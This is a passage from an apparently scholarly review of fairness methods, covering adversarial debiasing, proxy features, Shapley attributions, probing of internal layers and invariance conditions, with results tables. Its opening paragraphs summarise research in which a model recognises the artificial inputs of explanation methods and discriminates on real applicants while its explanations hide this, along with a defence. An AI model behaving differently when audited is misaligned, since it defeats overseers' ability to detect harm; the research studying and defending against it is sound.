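Some attacks exploit the unrealistic profiles of people that explanation methods create. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model can recognise many of these artificial inputs and treat them differently from real ones. It can discriminate against real applicants while its explanations give race no importance. *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this to the diesel cars that reduced their emissions only during official tests.

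Their defence makes the artificial people harder to recognise. They train a data generator to learn how features occur together, then use its output in the explanation. This made both SHAP and LIME, another explanation method, more resistant to the attack, even when the attacker had access to the same generators. In studies of reliance, however, the defence may give a score to a feature that the model does not use, because more realistic samples probably bring interventional values closer to conditional ones.

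Combining several explanation methods can also help against manipulated inputs, according to the 2023 survey. But it would not have exposed the networks of Dimanov and colleagues, which lowered the sensitive feature's rank under six methods at once. Measuring the group gap on real cases is a useful check because it needs no artificial people. An auditor can also choose the background independently and ask for both the original and the encoded data.

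### Attributing bias to parts of a language model

A similar problem arises when researchers attribute bias to a model's internal components instead of its input features. Language models contain attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text. Several methods score each head for its contribution to biased answers, then switch off the highest-scoring heads.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested one of these methods on two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question offered a choice between two social groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Choosing a group counted as unfair, and declining to choose counted as fair.

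At first, the scores seemed to measure answer length. Declining usually took more words than choosing, and in Qwen the heads' bias scores correlated at −0.95 with scores based on length alone. Alam then asked the same questions with different instructions, some requesting long answers and others short ones. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the bias score. Across all the answers, the choice of instructions explained 64% of the variation.

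This ruled out length as the main explanation but did not establish that the heads carried bias. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the "unfair" label coincided with the presence of a group's name, largely because choosing a group means naming it. These answers therefore cannot show whether the heads were responding to bias or to words such as "men" and "women".

Switching off the selected heads did not make the models fairer. Switching off one set appeared to reduce the rate of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but this was because it damaged the model, and 31% of the resulting answers could not be classified as fair or unfair. Switching off heads associated with fair answers did make the models decline to answer less often, which suggests that the experiment could detect real effects.

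Alam used only 60 questions to select the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work, so a larger study might find an effect. The results leave open whether bias has a location in a language model. They do show that a score can have several possible explanations when different factors occur together in the data, and that telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that changes one factor while holding the others fixed.

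### What a before-and-after comparison should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution. The items to report include the kind of Shapley value, the background, the feature encoding, the random seeds, and whether the scores are signed or absolute. A study of debiasing should keep these the same before and after debiasing, except that it should use several seeds for each model.

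The checklist covers attribution in general. A fairness study should also report the gap between groups and the model's accuracy, since a model can close the gap by making useless predictions. It should give each feature's signed share of that gap too, because absolute values would hide a reversal in sign.

The study should also report the shares of the main proxies, individually and in total. Without them, readers can't tell whether the share of sex fell only because marital status took its place. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) provides statistical tests for such shares and finds, on census income data, that age, working hours and marital status produce a gap between men and women. But tests on one model can't replace retraining with different seeds, because the shares may vary between seeds.

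Finally, the study should change the sensitive attribute directly and report how far and in which direction the model's scores move. This measures reliance without dividing credit among correlated features, although some of the altered inputs will still describe unrealistic people.

Each existing study of adversarial debiasing meets part of this standard. Combining Begley and colleagues' signed shares with a direct test of reliance, on networks trained from many seeds, would show how often adversarial debiasing increases reliance on sex in the Adult task and how often it only reverses the direction of that reliance.

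## Experiments that withhold the attribute from the model

Attribution scores estimate how a trained model uses a feature. A more direct test of whether adversarial debiasing depends on the sensitive attribute is to train one predictor that receives the attribute and another that does not, then compare them. The adversary needs the attribute in both cases, but only during training. If the predictor uses the attribute to offset group differences, withholding it should make parity harder to reach, unless proxies can take its place.

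### Adversarial debiasing on 23 datasets

In 2025, Minatel and colleagues ran this comparison on 23 datasets from health care, finance, criminal justice and other fields. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They did this for 20 training lengths, from 50 to 240 passes through the data, and averaged the results. They left all other settings at AIF360's defaults.

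Their parity ratio divides the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so 1 means perfect parity. They measured predictive performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" classes, where 1 is perfect. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the model correctly identifies with the share of predictions of that class that are correct.

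On average, the predictors without the attribute did better on both measures. Their parity ratio was 0.71, against 0.57 with the attribute, and their macro F1 was 0.89, against 0.81. The true positive rates of the two groups were also closer, with a ratio of 0.78 against 0.63. Minatel and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the attribute out, except perhaps in health care, where the results were mixed.

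A network that receives the attribute can always give it zero weight, so the best network with the attribute is at least as good as the best one without it. If networks with the attribute do worse on both parity and F1, training must have missed a better solution. The averages therefore reflect how default training handles the extra input more than what that input makes possible, which makes them weak evidence against compensating use.

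Much of the difference also comes from a single survey. Nine of the 23 datasets cover the same 1,885 people, and each concerns the use of a different drug. The sensitive attribute is ethnicity, and only about 165 of these people are non-White, which leaves about 33 in each test set. The subset averages below are calculated from the results for each dataset.

| | Parity ratio without | Parity ratio with | Macro F1 without | Macro F1 with |
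|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 datasets | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Nine drug-use datasets | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Other 14 datasets | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Census Income (one of the 14) | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Outside the drug survey, the attribute made almost no difference to average parity. The differences on all four of the study's measures were statistically significant in 15 datasets, but the networks compared differ mainly in how long they trained on data from the same people. The tests therefore show that a difference persists across training lengths, but provide less evidence about whether it would recur with new data.

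Some of the networks that received the sensitive attribute seem to have failed to train. In the alcohol dataset, 98% of people belong to the positive class, so always predicting "yes" would give a macro F1 of about 0.50, but the networks that received ethnicity averaged 0.43. In the Ricci dataset, which covers 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, the networks that received race averaged 0.29, which is also worse than giving everyone the same prediction.

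The Ricci scores that Minatel and colleagues report may come from a network that was never trained. In the source code of an older AIF360 release, the network is updated only after each full batch of 128 cases. Four-fifths of the Ricci data is only 94 people, too few to fill a batch, so that code would leave the network at its random starting weights. This explanation holds only if the release they used works the same way.

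In larger datasets, an attribute column might also make it easier to overshoot parity, since changing its weights shifts a whole group's scores at once. The parity ratio cannot confirm this because it does not show which group is favored.

### The exception on Census Income

Minatel and colleagues compared White men with everyone else on Census Income, which is another name for the Adult dataset. The usual pattern reversed, with a parity ratio of 0.34 without the attribute and 0.79 with it.

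This result is consistent with compensating use of the attribute. In Adult, marital status and other features differ greatly between groups, and a network that receives the attribute can offset that difference directly. The other scores also fit this explanation. With the attribute, the ratio of true positive rates fell from 0.87 to 0.67 and macro F1 from 0.98 to 0.92. Some loss of this kind is likely when a model gives similar rates of positive predictions to groups with very different shares of high earners.

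But the size of the effect is surprising, because Adult also has strong proxies for sex. A network without the attribute could have inferred it from the relationship column and made much the same correction. Perhaps the default adversary weight was strong enough to make a network use an explicit column, but too weak to make it infer sex from proxies. The effect was reversed on the Dutch census data, where sex is the sensitive attribute and the parity ratio was 0.64 without it and 0.56 with it. Minatel and colleagues did not measure how much each feature contributed to the predictions, so their results cannot show how any of these networks used the attribute.

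The scores themselves are also questionable. A macro F1 of 0.98 on Census Income is far above what other researchers achieve. Zhang and colleagues reached an accuracy of 86.0% on this task without debiasing, and macro F1 is usually lower than accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. On a dataset of credit card defaults in Taiwan, Minatel and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.99, while Lipton and colleagues reached an accuracy of 82%.

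Scores this high suggest an error, such as the label leaking into the inputs. A leak would also affect the parity ratios, because a near-perfect predictor reproduces the gap in the labels. In Adult, the share of women with a high income is about 0.36 times the share of men. The ratio of 0.34 without the attribute is close to what a perfect predictor would produce, although it is for slightly different groups.

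The Census Income result is therefore only suggestive. Minatel and colleagues plan to vary the adversary weight and compare the best settings with and without the attribute, which would be a fairer test.

### Proxies in place of the attribute

Experiments by Lipton and colleagues show more clearly what a model does when it must equalise outcomes without access to the attribute. They used a 2017 method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, which trains a classifier while limiting the correlation between its score and the sensitive attribute.

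In the hair-length simulation, women's hair was on average more than twice as long as men's. The constrained classifier rewarded long hair and so hired women at 105% of the men's rate.

The method also relied on proxies in data on real applicants. Lipton and colleagues used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty had judged whether each applicant was good enough, and men and women passed at nearly the same rate. To simulate discrimination, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the successful women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59), mainly because the share of women varied between countries and fields of interest.

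An ordinary logistic regression trained on these labels admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The constraint raised this to 77.6%, the highest ratio at any setting. It also led to the rejection of 43 applicants whom the ordinary model had admitted. Five of them were women, each with features more typical of the male applicants. Many of the newly admitted applicants were men with features more typical of women.

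Separate cut-offs for men and women did better, bringing the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

Lipton and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five public datasets. Each ratio below is the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's. The last column uses cut-offs that match the constrained classifier's accuracy.

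| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, constrained | Ratio, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 0.85 | 0.85 | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 0.89 | 0.89 | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default, gender | 0.82 | 0.74 | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition, marital status | 0.87 | 0.86 | 65% | 69% | 100% |
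| Customer attrition, marital status | 0.80 | 0.79 | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Separate cut-offs for each group came at least as close to parity as the constrained classifiers in every case. But two of the constrained classifiers ended up further from parity than the ordinary ones, probably because the algorithm controls the ratio only approximately. The Adult dataset has proxies that a better method could have used. The credit comparison also favors the cut-offs, because the constrained classifier had already lost eight points of accuracy, which left a lot of room for the cut-offs to give up accuracy for parity.

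These classifiers were trained with a constraint instead of an adversary, so the percentages do not apply to adversarial debiasing. An adversary can detect non-linear relationships that a limit on correlation would miss, and a neural network can combine proxies in more complicated ways than a logistic regression can.

However, the mechanism should still apply. Both methods use the attribute in training and measure only how the output relates to it, and neither penalizes the use of an irrelevant feature. Divol and Gaucher's theorem also holds regardless of how the predictor is trained. It shows that the best predictor that satisfies parity without access to the attribute relies on an estimate of it. A neural network might even substitute this estimate for the attribute more completely, because it can estimate the attribute more accurately.

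### How much the other features give away

Two papers from 2026 measure how much information about the sensitive attribute remains in the data after it is removed. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) predicted gender from the other features in the Taiwan credit data, which covers 30,000 people, with a best AUC of 0.65. Age was the strongest predictor, followed by marital status. Among the purely financial features, the credit limit and the latest bill were the strongest predictors.

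Navya and colleagues' models for predicting default were already close to parity between men and women. They still conclude that the models discriminate through proxies, which goes further than their evidence. A feature can reveal gender while the model uses it only for what it indicates about default.

The AUC does show how much information a predictor could use to compensate if it could not use gender. In this dataset the proxies are fairly weak and there is little gap to offset, so withholding gender should hardly matter. Minatel and colleagues found a parity ratio of 0.85 without it and 0.84 with it, though their scores may be weak evidence.

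The gap is much larger in Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026). Barach trained a logistic regression on Adult as a stand-in for hiring software, treating a high predicted income as a decision to advance the applicant. The model's inputs were sex, race, whether the person was over 40, education, weekly hours and type of employer. The model advanced women at 0.078 times the rate for men. Under the four-fifths rule, a common US test for adverse impact in hiring, this ratio should be at least 0.80.

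The audit replaces each applicant's sex, race and age group with common baseline values, recomputes the score, and flags the decision if it changes. Correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio for sex to 0.449 and the ratio for race from 0.386 to 0.582. On COMPAS, the same procedure raised the ratio for race from 0.645 to 0.703.

This correction removes the model's reliance on the protected features without retraining it. The remaining gap comes from education, hours and type of employer, which Barach had classed as legitimate. The inputs did not include marital status or relationship, the strongest proxies in the Adult dataset, so a gap of this size can arise without them. Adversarial training would push the model to close the gap, and without the attribute the model could do so only by offsetting one of these features with another or by using them less.

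The improvement from 0.078 to 0.449 also came largely from rejecting people who had been advancing. The correction changed 8.0% of all decisions, with 0.9% going from rejection to acceptance and 7.1% from acceptance to rejection. This would cut the share of applicants who advance from 12.8% to about 6.6%, probably because the baseline treats everyone as under 40, while older people in the Adult dataset tend to earn more.

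### When withholding the attribute helps

The datasets differ in how large a gap between groups the other features produce and in how well those features predict the attribute, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

If the other features account for little or none of the difference in outcomes between groups, withholding the attribute removes most of that difference. It also prevents the model from learning to use the column inappropriately, which may be the main benefit in small datasets such as the drug survey.

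If the other features contain a large gap between groups and predict the sensitive attribute well, withholding the attribute mostly changes how the model computes its correction for that gap. A strong enough adversary will lead the model to build a substitute for the attribute from proxies, and an auditor who changes only the recorded sex would not detect it.

A large gap with weak proxies is the hardest case, because the model cannot tell accurately whose score to adjust. It must leave part of the gap open or discard useful information. The admissions classifier stalled at 77.6% in a dataset where gender was barely predictable. The limits of its algorithm may have contributed, but the data held too little information about gender for an accurate correction.

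### Who is harmed within a group

A correction through proxies, unlike a separate cut-off for each group, changes how people rank within a group. It raises the scores of people who look typical of the disadvantaged group and lowers the scores of those who don't, whichever group they belong to.

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, measured this reordering for several methods, including adversarial debiasing with AIF360's default settings. They compared each debiased network's ranking with an ordinary network's. Their rank correlations imply that adversarial debiasing reversed the order of about 11% of pairs of women and 9% of pairs of men on Adult. On COMPAS, it reversed about 4% of pairs of Black defendants and 3% of pairs of other defendants.

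The new ranking was sometimes more accurate. On the Adult dataset, the AUC for predicting high income rose from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men. But on data about 649 Portuguese school students, the AUC among boys fell from 0.819 to 0.757, and the gap in positive predictions, which already favoured girls, grew from 10 points to 57.

Proxies don't account for all of this reordering. Two ordinary networks trained with different random seeds would also rank people somewhat differently. Goethals and colleagues did not compare networks with and without the attribute.

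The random seed can strongly affect whose decisions adversarial debiasing changes. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, repeated the method ten times on each of five datasets, with demographic parity as the criterion. On Adult, an average run changed 11.6% of an ordinary network's decisions, but only 4.2% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. Nearly two-thirds of those affected in a typical run would therefore have kept their original decision in at least one other run. On COMPAS, the average run changed 16.5% of decisions, and 1.5% of people had theirs changed in all ten.

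Separate cut-offs were much more consistent than adversarial debiasing. On Adult they changed 8.6% of decisions on average, and 8.5% of decisions changed in every run. This is partly because the cut-offs adjust one fixed network, while adversarial training starts again each time. Still, a person who loses a loan or a job offer through adversarial debiasing may have lost it because of randomness in training.

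On Adult, adversarial debiasing mostly changed men's predictions from positive to negative. The predictors in this study could use the attribute, so the burden fell mainly on the advantaged group. The admissions experiment shows how withholding the attribute can spread the burden to members of the disadvantaged group.

Reordering people within a group makes sense only if bias has affected some of them more than others. Suppose discrimination lowers every woman's score by 10% at each level of education. The women are still in the right order, and a cut-off 10% lower for women restores the fair decisions exactly. Goethals and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs are enough whenever bias does not change the order within each group. Favier and Calders (2024) conclude in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* that if a method reorders people within a group, the common assumptions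 about how bias arises must be false for that data, so reordering should not be an expected result of debiasing.

A correction through proxies rests on the implicit assumption that the most typical members of a group have suffered the most. This could be true if, for example, employers had penalised career breaks rather than women as such. It was false in the admissions data, because Lipton and colleagues had chosen at random which successful women to relabel. Women with male-typical features were therefore as likely as any others to face the simulated discrimination, and five of them then lost their places because of the correction.

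## What internal layers reveal about group membership

To correct its scores by group, a network that does not receive the sensitive attribute has to estimate it from other features. That estimate should exist somewhere in its internal layers. Researchers can look for it by freezing the network's weights and training a separate classifier, or probe, to predict the attribute from the outputs of one layer.

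### Probing networks trained for parity

In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) used probes to find out whether networks trained for demographic parity stop distinguishing between groups or get better at it. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the CelebA photographs, using nine of the dataset's 40 labels, such as "smiling", "young", "attractive" and "male". They paired each label as the prediction target with each of the other eight as the sensitive attribute, which gives 72 pairs.

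They did not use an adversary. They added a regulariser, which is an extra term in the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (average score in one group − average score in the other)²

The weight λ sets how strongly training enforces parity. For each pair, Lohaus and colleagues trained networks at twelve values of λ from 0 to 30. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the sensitive attribute from the 2,048 numbers in each network's last layer. The network's score is a weighted sum of these numbers.

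Kendall's tau between λ and the probe's accuracy measures the trend. It compares every two networks in a pair's set, and is +1 if the network with the larger λ always has the higher probe accuracy and −1 if it always has the lower. The correlation was positive for 71 of the 72 pairs and statistically significant for 62. The one negative value was not significant. With "attractive" as the target and "male" as the sensitive attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points to 98%.

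The trend also appeared in a smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small, and on FairFace, a dataset of about 108,000 photographs labelled by race, gender and age. A regulariser that used the absolute difference instead of the square produced a significant trend less often. "Massaging" changes the training labels instead of the loss, relabelling the most promising negative cases in the disadvantaged group as positive and the weakest positive cases in the advantaged group as negative. It produced the trend mainly when the sensitive attribute was "male".

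The theory of compensating use explains the trend. The most accurate classifier under parity adjusts scores by group. In these networks, any adjustment for gender has to be a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer, so a layer in which a weighted sum separates men from women helps the network make that adjustment. The theory fits less well for some pairs, where the probe's accuracy rose a lot even though the ordinary network was already close to parity, leaving little gap to offset.

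### Rebuilding a fair network from two heads

A probe can show that a layer contains information about gender, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that uses gender explicitly, then checked whether the parity-trained networks behave the same way.

Their network has two heads, meaning two sets of output weights on the same last layer. One head, f, predicts the target, and the other, g, predicts gender. Training minimises the errors of both, so it rewards layers that reveal gender, whereas an adversary penalises them. After training, they add the two outputs:

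F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

Here a₁ shifts the score according to the person's inferred gender, and a₂ shifts everyone's score by the same amount. Both heads are weighted sums of the same numbers, so F is also a weighted sum of those numbers, and a single head can replace the two. The finished network has the same architecture as an ordinary one, with no separate component for gender.

This network was about as accurate as the separate cut-offs of Lipton and colleagues, which need each person's true group. When the target was "attractive" and the gap had to shrink by 80%, the network classified 77.0% of people correctly, compared with 77.2% for separate cut-offs. The regulariser never reached that level of parity.

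Lohaus and colleagues then chose a₁ and a₂ so that F reproduced the decisions of each parity-trained network as closely as possible. For "attractive", F agreed with the parity-trained network about as often as two parity-trained networks with different random seeds agreed with each other. Subtracting a multiple of g from a parity-trained network's score also recovered the decisions of an ordinary network about as well as retraining did. The match was sometimes worse. For ResNet-50 networks that predicted "young", for instance, F agreed with the fairest networks less often than retrained networks did.

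### Changing the inferred gender

Lohaus and colleagues used the separate gender term to test how a decision would change if the network inferred a different gender. For each person in the test set, they replaced g(x) with its median value for the other gender and recomputed the decision.

For the fairest networks that predicted "attractive", up to 30% of decisions changed, and with massaging up to 35% did. Retraining with a new random seed changed only about 7%. One group only gained positive decisions and the other only lost them, as would happen if each group had its own cut-off. For "smiling", the regulariser had reduced the gap only from 15 to 10 points, and few decisions changed. Lohaus and colleagues say it is difficult to tell in such cases whether the network treats men and women differently. Where the effect is large, they conclude that it does, and argue that this is likely to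 be unlawful in many US settings.

The 30% figure measures the size of the correction, which may differ from the network's total reliance on gender because the test changes only g, and f may also respond to gender. Suppose an ordinary score is X + A and X has the same distribution in both groups. Parity then requires the score X, which does not rely on A. With two heads, this score is f − g, where f = X + A and g = A. Changing g alone would move the score by one point, so the test would wrongly indicate that it relies on A.

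The probe results make this explanation unlikely for CelebA, because gender should not become easier to recover from a network that has merely stopped using it. Together, the two results are good evidence of compensating use, but they do not show what share of people would have received a different decision if their gender had been different.

### Regularisers and adversaries

Lohaus and colleagues did not analyse methods that try to remove the sensitive attribute from an internal layer, including adversarial ones, and they did not expect the same result from them. If such a method works, a probe on that layer should be unable to predict the attribute. They left open whether the network might still distinguish between groups in earlier layers.

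This exception does not clearly cover the standard procedure of Zhang and colleagues. Their adversary receives only the predictor's score, so, like the regulariser, it constrains the output but not the internal layers. If parity requires a correction for gender, a network trained this way should also benefit from a last layer that reveals gender. An adversary attached to an internal layer may not remove the attribute from that layer.

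### Adversaries that miss what a probe finds

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user, while an adversary tries to predict the author's race, gender or age from them. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the adversary fail. Each label had equal numbers of tweets from each group, so random guesses about the attribute would be right 50% of the time.

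The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about chance and stayed there. In the experiment on sentiment and race, it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On a further 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe reached 59.7%.

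| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information about group membership, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. This is probably because the encoder keeps changing to defeat the adversary's current weights, so the adversary can perform at chance just because its weights are out of date. A probe trains on a fixed encoder, so it can learn to detect the information that remains.

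Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, larger adversary weights and several adversaries at once. These helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. They advise against trusting adversarial training to remove it without checking. The race results may be an extreme case, because an algorithm assigned the race labels using each writer's location and choice of words, which makes the labels easier to predict from text than race itself would be.

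The remaining information probably had nothing to do with compensation, because race, gender and age were unrelated to the labels in these data and the network had no difference in base rates to offset. Words that help to predict sentiment may differ between dialects. When Elazar and Goldberg changed the data so that one group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones, a probe on a network without an adversary recovered race 73.5% of the time, up from 64.5%.

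### When the label and the attribute are correlated

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues studied such correlations more systematically in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), training about 3,000 models. One of their datasets has handwritten digits on blue or red backgrounds. The task is to classify each digit as even or odd, and the background colour is the sensitive attribute. The researchers could therefore set the correlation between label and attribute to any level.

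The table compares an ordinary network with the demographic parity version of LAFTR, a method by David Madras and colleagues that attaches an adversary to an internal layer. The gap is the difference in positive predictions between blue and red images.

| Share of even and odd training digits on blue | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: gap | Ordinary: probe | LAFTR: accuracy | LAFTR: gap | LAFTR: probe |
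|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 95% | 2 points | 91% | 96% | 1 point | 100% |
| 10% and 90% | 81% | 35 points | 96% | 92% | 15 points | 100% |
| 1% and 99% | 56% | 86 points | 98% | 65% | 70 points | 99% |

The test images had an even mix of colours for both labels, so blue and red images showed the same mix of digits. A large gap between them can therefore come only from the network's use of colour. In the middle row, adversarial training more than halved this gap even though a probe could still recover the colour perfectly, so the network still encoded colour but relied on it less. In the last row, colour predicted the label almost perfectly during training, and both networks relied on it heavily.

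Reddy and colleagues report that debiased models often contained more information about the sensitive attribute than ordinary ones. They suggest that the methods succeed mainly by balancing groups through the loss rather than by removing the attribute. One weakness of the comparison is that the tables give the best value of each measure over several settings, so figures in the same row may come from different networks. If "best" also means highest for the probe for the sensitive attribute, the debiased models had more chances to reach a high figure than the ordinary ones.

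On the Adult dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute, adversarial training hid group membership better than it did on the images. A probe identified the age group about 65% of the time in ordinary networks and 55% to 60% of the time in the LAFTR networks that aimed at parity. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to age being only one of 112 inputs in Adult, while the background fills much of each image. Another possible reason is that the LAFTR networks had a layer of only eight numbers, compared with 16 in the ordinary network, which left less room for information of any kind. When the age groups were balanced, the LAFTR networks were also less accurate, at 71% compared with 78%.

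Reddy and colleagues also tried the output-level adversary of Zhang and colleagues, but dropped it because training remained very unstable even after an extensive search for better settings. They therefore did not test whether this adversary makes group membership easier to recover.

### Adversaries on earlier layers

An adversary near the output may also act too late in the network. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit. They then tested the networks on plain digits, which a network could classify only if it had learned their shapes. Their adversary was a linear classifier trained to detect stripes, and training penalised the size of the classifier's weights.

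With this adversary on the layer just before the output, two of the networks classified up to 98% of the plain digits correctly. A third network, whose middle layers were much wider than its later ones, reached only 84%. Adding an adversary to its widest middle layer raised its accuracy to about 98%. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that when a wide layer feeds into a narrow one, the network mixes the stripes with the digit's shape, so removing one damages the other.

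The experiment shows that an adversary's success can depend on which layers it covers. It does not involve fairness, however, and it does not show whether debiased networks distinguish between men and women in their earlier layers.

### Two kinds of invariance

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that hiding group membership completely is often the wrong goal. They distinguish two conditions on an internal layer Z. Marginal invariance requires Z to have the same distribution in every group:

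P(Z | A = 0) = P(Z | A = 1)

Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same label:

P(Z | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z | A = 1, Y = y), for every y

If the prediction depends only on the internal representation Z, marginal invariance (Z has the same distribution in every group) guarantees demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance (Z has the same distribution in every group within each class) guarantees equalised odds. These two criteria conflict when the groups have different base rates (shares of positive labels), so the two kinds of invariance conflict too.

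Unequal base rates also limit accuracy. Let π₀ and π₁ be the groups' base rates, and let e₀ and e₁ be the shares of each group that the classifier gets wrong. Under demographic parity,

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Suppose the classifier gives a positive prediction to the same share q of each group. In a group where the true share of positives is π, its error rate is at least |q − π|. The error rates for the two groups therefore add up to at least |q − π₀| + |q − π₁|, which is never less than |π₀ − π₁|. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, so the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. A classifier that made no mistakes about men would misclassify at least 20% of women.

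Marginal invariance also depends on the population. The distribution of Z in a group is a mixture of its distributions among people with positive and negative labels, weighted by the base rate. If a disease becomes more common among women only, the mixture for women changes and marginal invariance generally fails. Class-conditional invariance still holds as long as the network still represents patients with the same label the same way. In one experiment, Parikh and colleagues trained networks on data with equal base rates and then tested them on increasingly unequal ones. The parity gap under marginal invariance grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalised-odds gap under class-conditional invariance fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

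### Finding a method that removes the attribute

Parikh and colleagues first tried adversarial training on chest X-rays, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They attached the adversary to an internal layer and tried eight strengths and five random seeds, but the networks still encoded sex. In their summary results for two heart and lung conditions, probes recovered sex with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 in ordinary networks. Yet the networks with the marginal version of the adversary had parity gaps of only 5 to 7 points, so a small gap between groups does not show that a network has stopped encoding group membership.

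They also found that after one method for removing sex, a linear probe could detect almost nothing, but non-linear probes recovered sex with an AUC of at least 0.83. A successful probe proves that information is present, but a probe may fail only because it is too simple. Lohaus and colleagues used only linear probes. That was reasonable for a last layer that feeds directly into a weighted sum, but their probes' accuracy may have risen partly because information that was already there became easier for a linear classifier to detect.

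For the main experiments, Parikh and colleagues used fair normalising flows. This method estimates each group's data distribution and learns an encoding that makes the distributions match, without an adversary. They ran 1,800 experiments on five tabular datasets, with four levels of base-rate difference and three random seeds, and varied the strength of the method, the size of the networks and the input features. The results therefore show what happens when a method removes most of the information about group membership, which adversarial training may not achieve.

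### The results on Adult and Dutch

The Dutch census task is to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation. In the condition the paper reports in most detail, Parikh and colleagues removed half the women with positive labels. After this, 6% of women and 31% of men had positive labels in Adult, compared with 20% and 62% in Dutch. The probe columns give the AUC of the best of several probes for sex, first among everyone and then among people with the same label.

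| Dataset and training | AUC for the task | Probe, everyone | Probe, same label | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
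| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

On the Dutch dataset, marginal invariance almost eliminated the parity gap, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the network became much less accurate. Across the whole dataset, the probes could hardly distinguish men from women, but they did so slightly better than before among people with the same label. When 62% of men and 20% of women have positive labels, the two groups can have the same overall distribution only if the network represents some men and women with the same label differently. Similarly, the score X − A + 0.5 from the earlier worked example is independent of A overall, but among people with the same outcome Y, those with A = 1 score half a point lower on average.

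The Dutch result does not depend on the missing women. With the original base rates of 33% and 63%, the equalised-odds gap under marginal invariance was still 0.27. The error rates for men and women summed to 0.70, more than twice the 0.30 minimum that parity imposes.

The Adult results are less secure because they depend on the decision threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose each network's threshold to separate positive from negative cases as well as possible. With a threshold of 0.5 instead, the equalised-odds gap on Adult was 0.39 for the ordinary network but only 0.06 under marginal invariance, because the debiased network made few positive predictions for anyone. On Dutch, the debiased network still had the larger gap at that threshold, at 0.22 compared with 0.06.

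The class-conditional figures also call for caution because the main results and an appendix listing individual runs disagree. On Adult, the appendix gives equalised-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for this method, far above the 0.08 in the main results. On Dutch, the appendix gives gaps of 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than the ordinary network's. The marginal figures in the appendix agree with those in the main results.

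Marginal invariance sometimes narrowed the equalised odds gap instead of widening it. The gap fell from 0.15 to 0.11 on COMPAS, and from about 0.10 to 0.05 on the chest X-rays, where base rates differed by about 10 points or less. The harm seems to depend on how far apart the base rates are and on how the ordinary model behaved.

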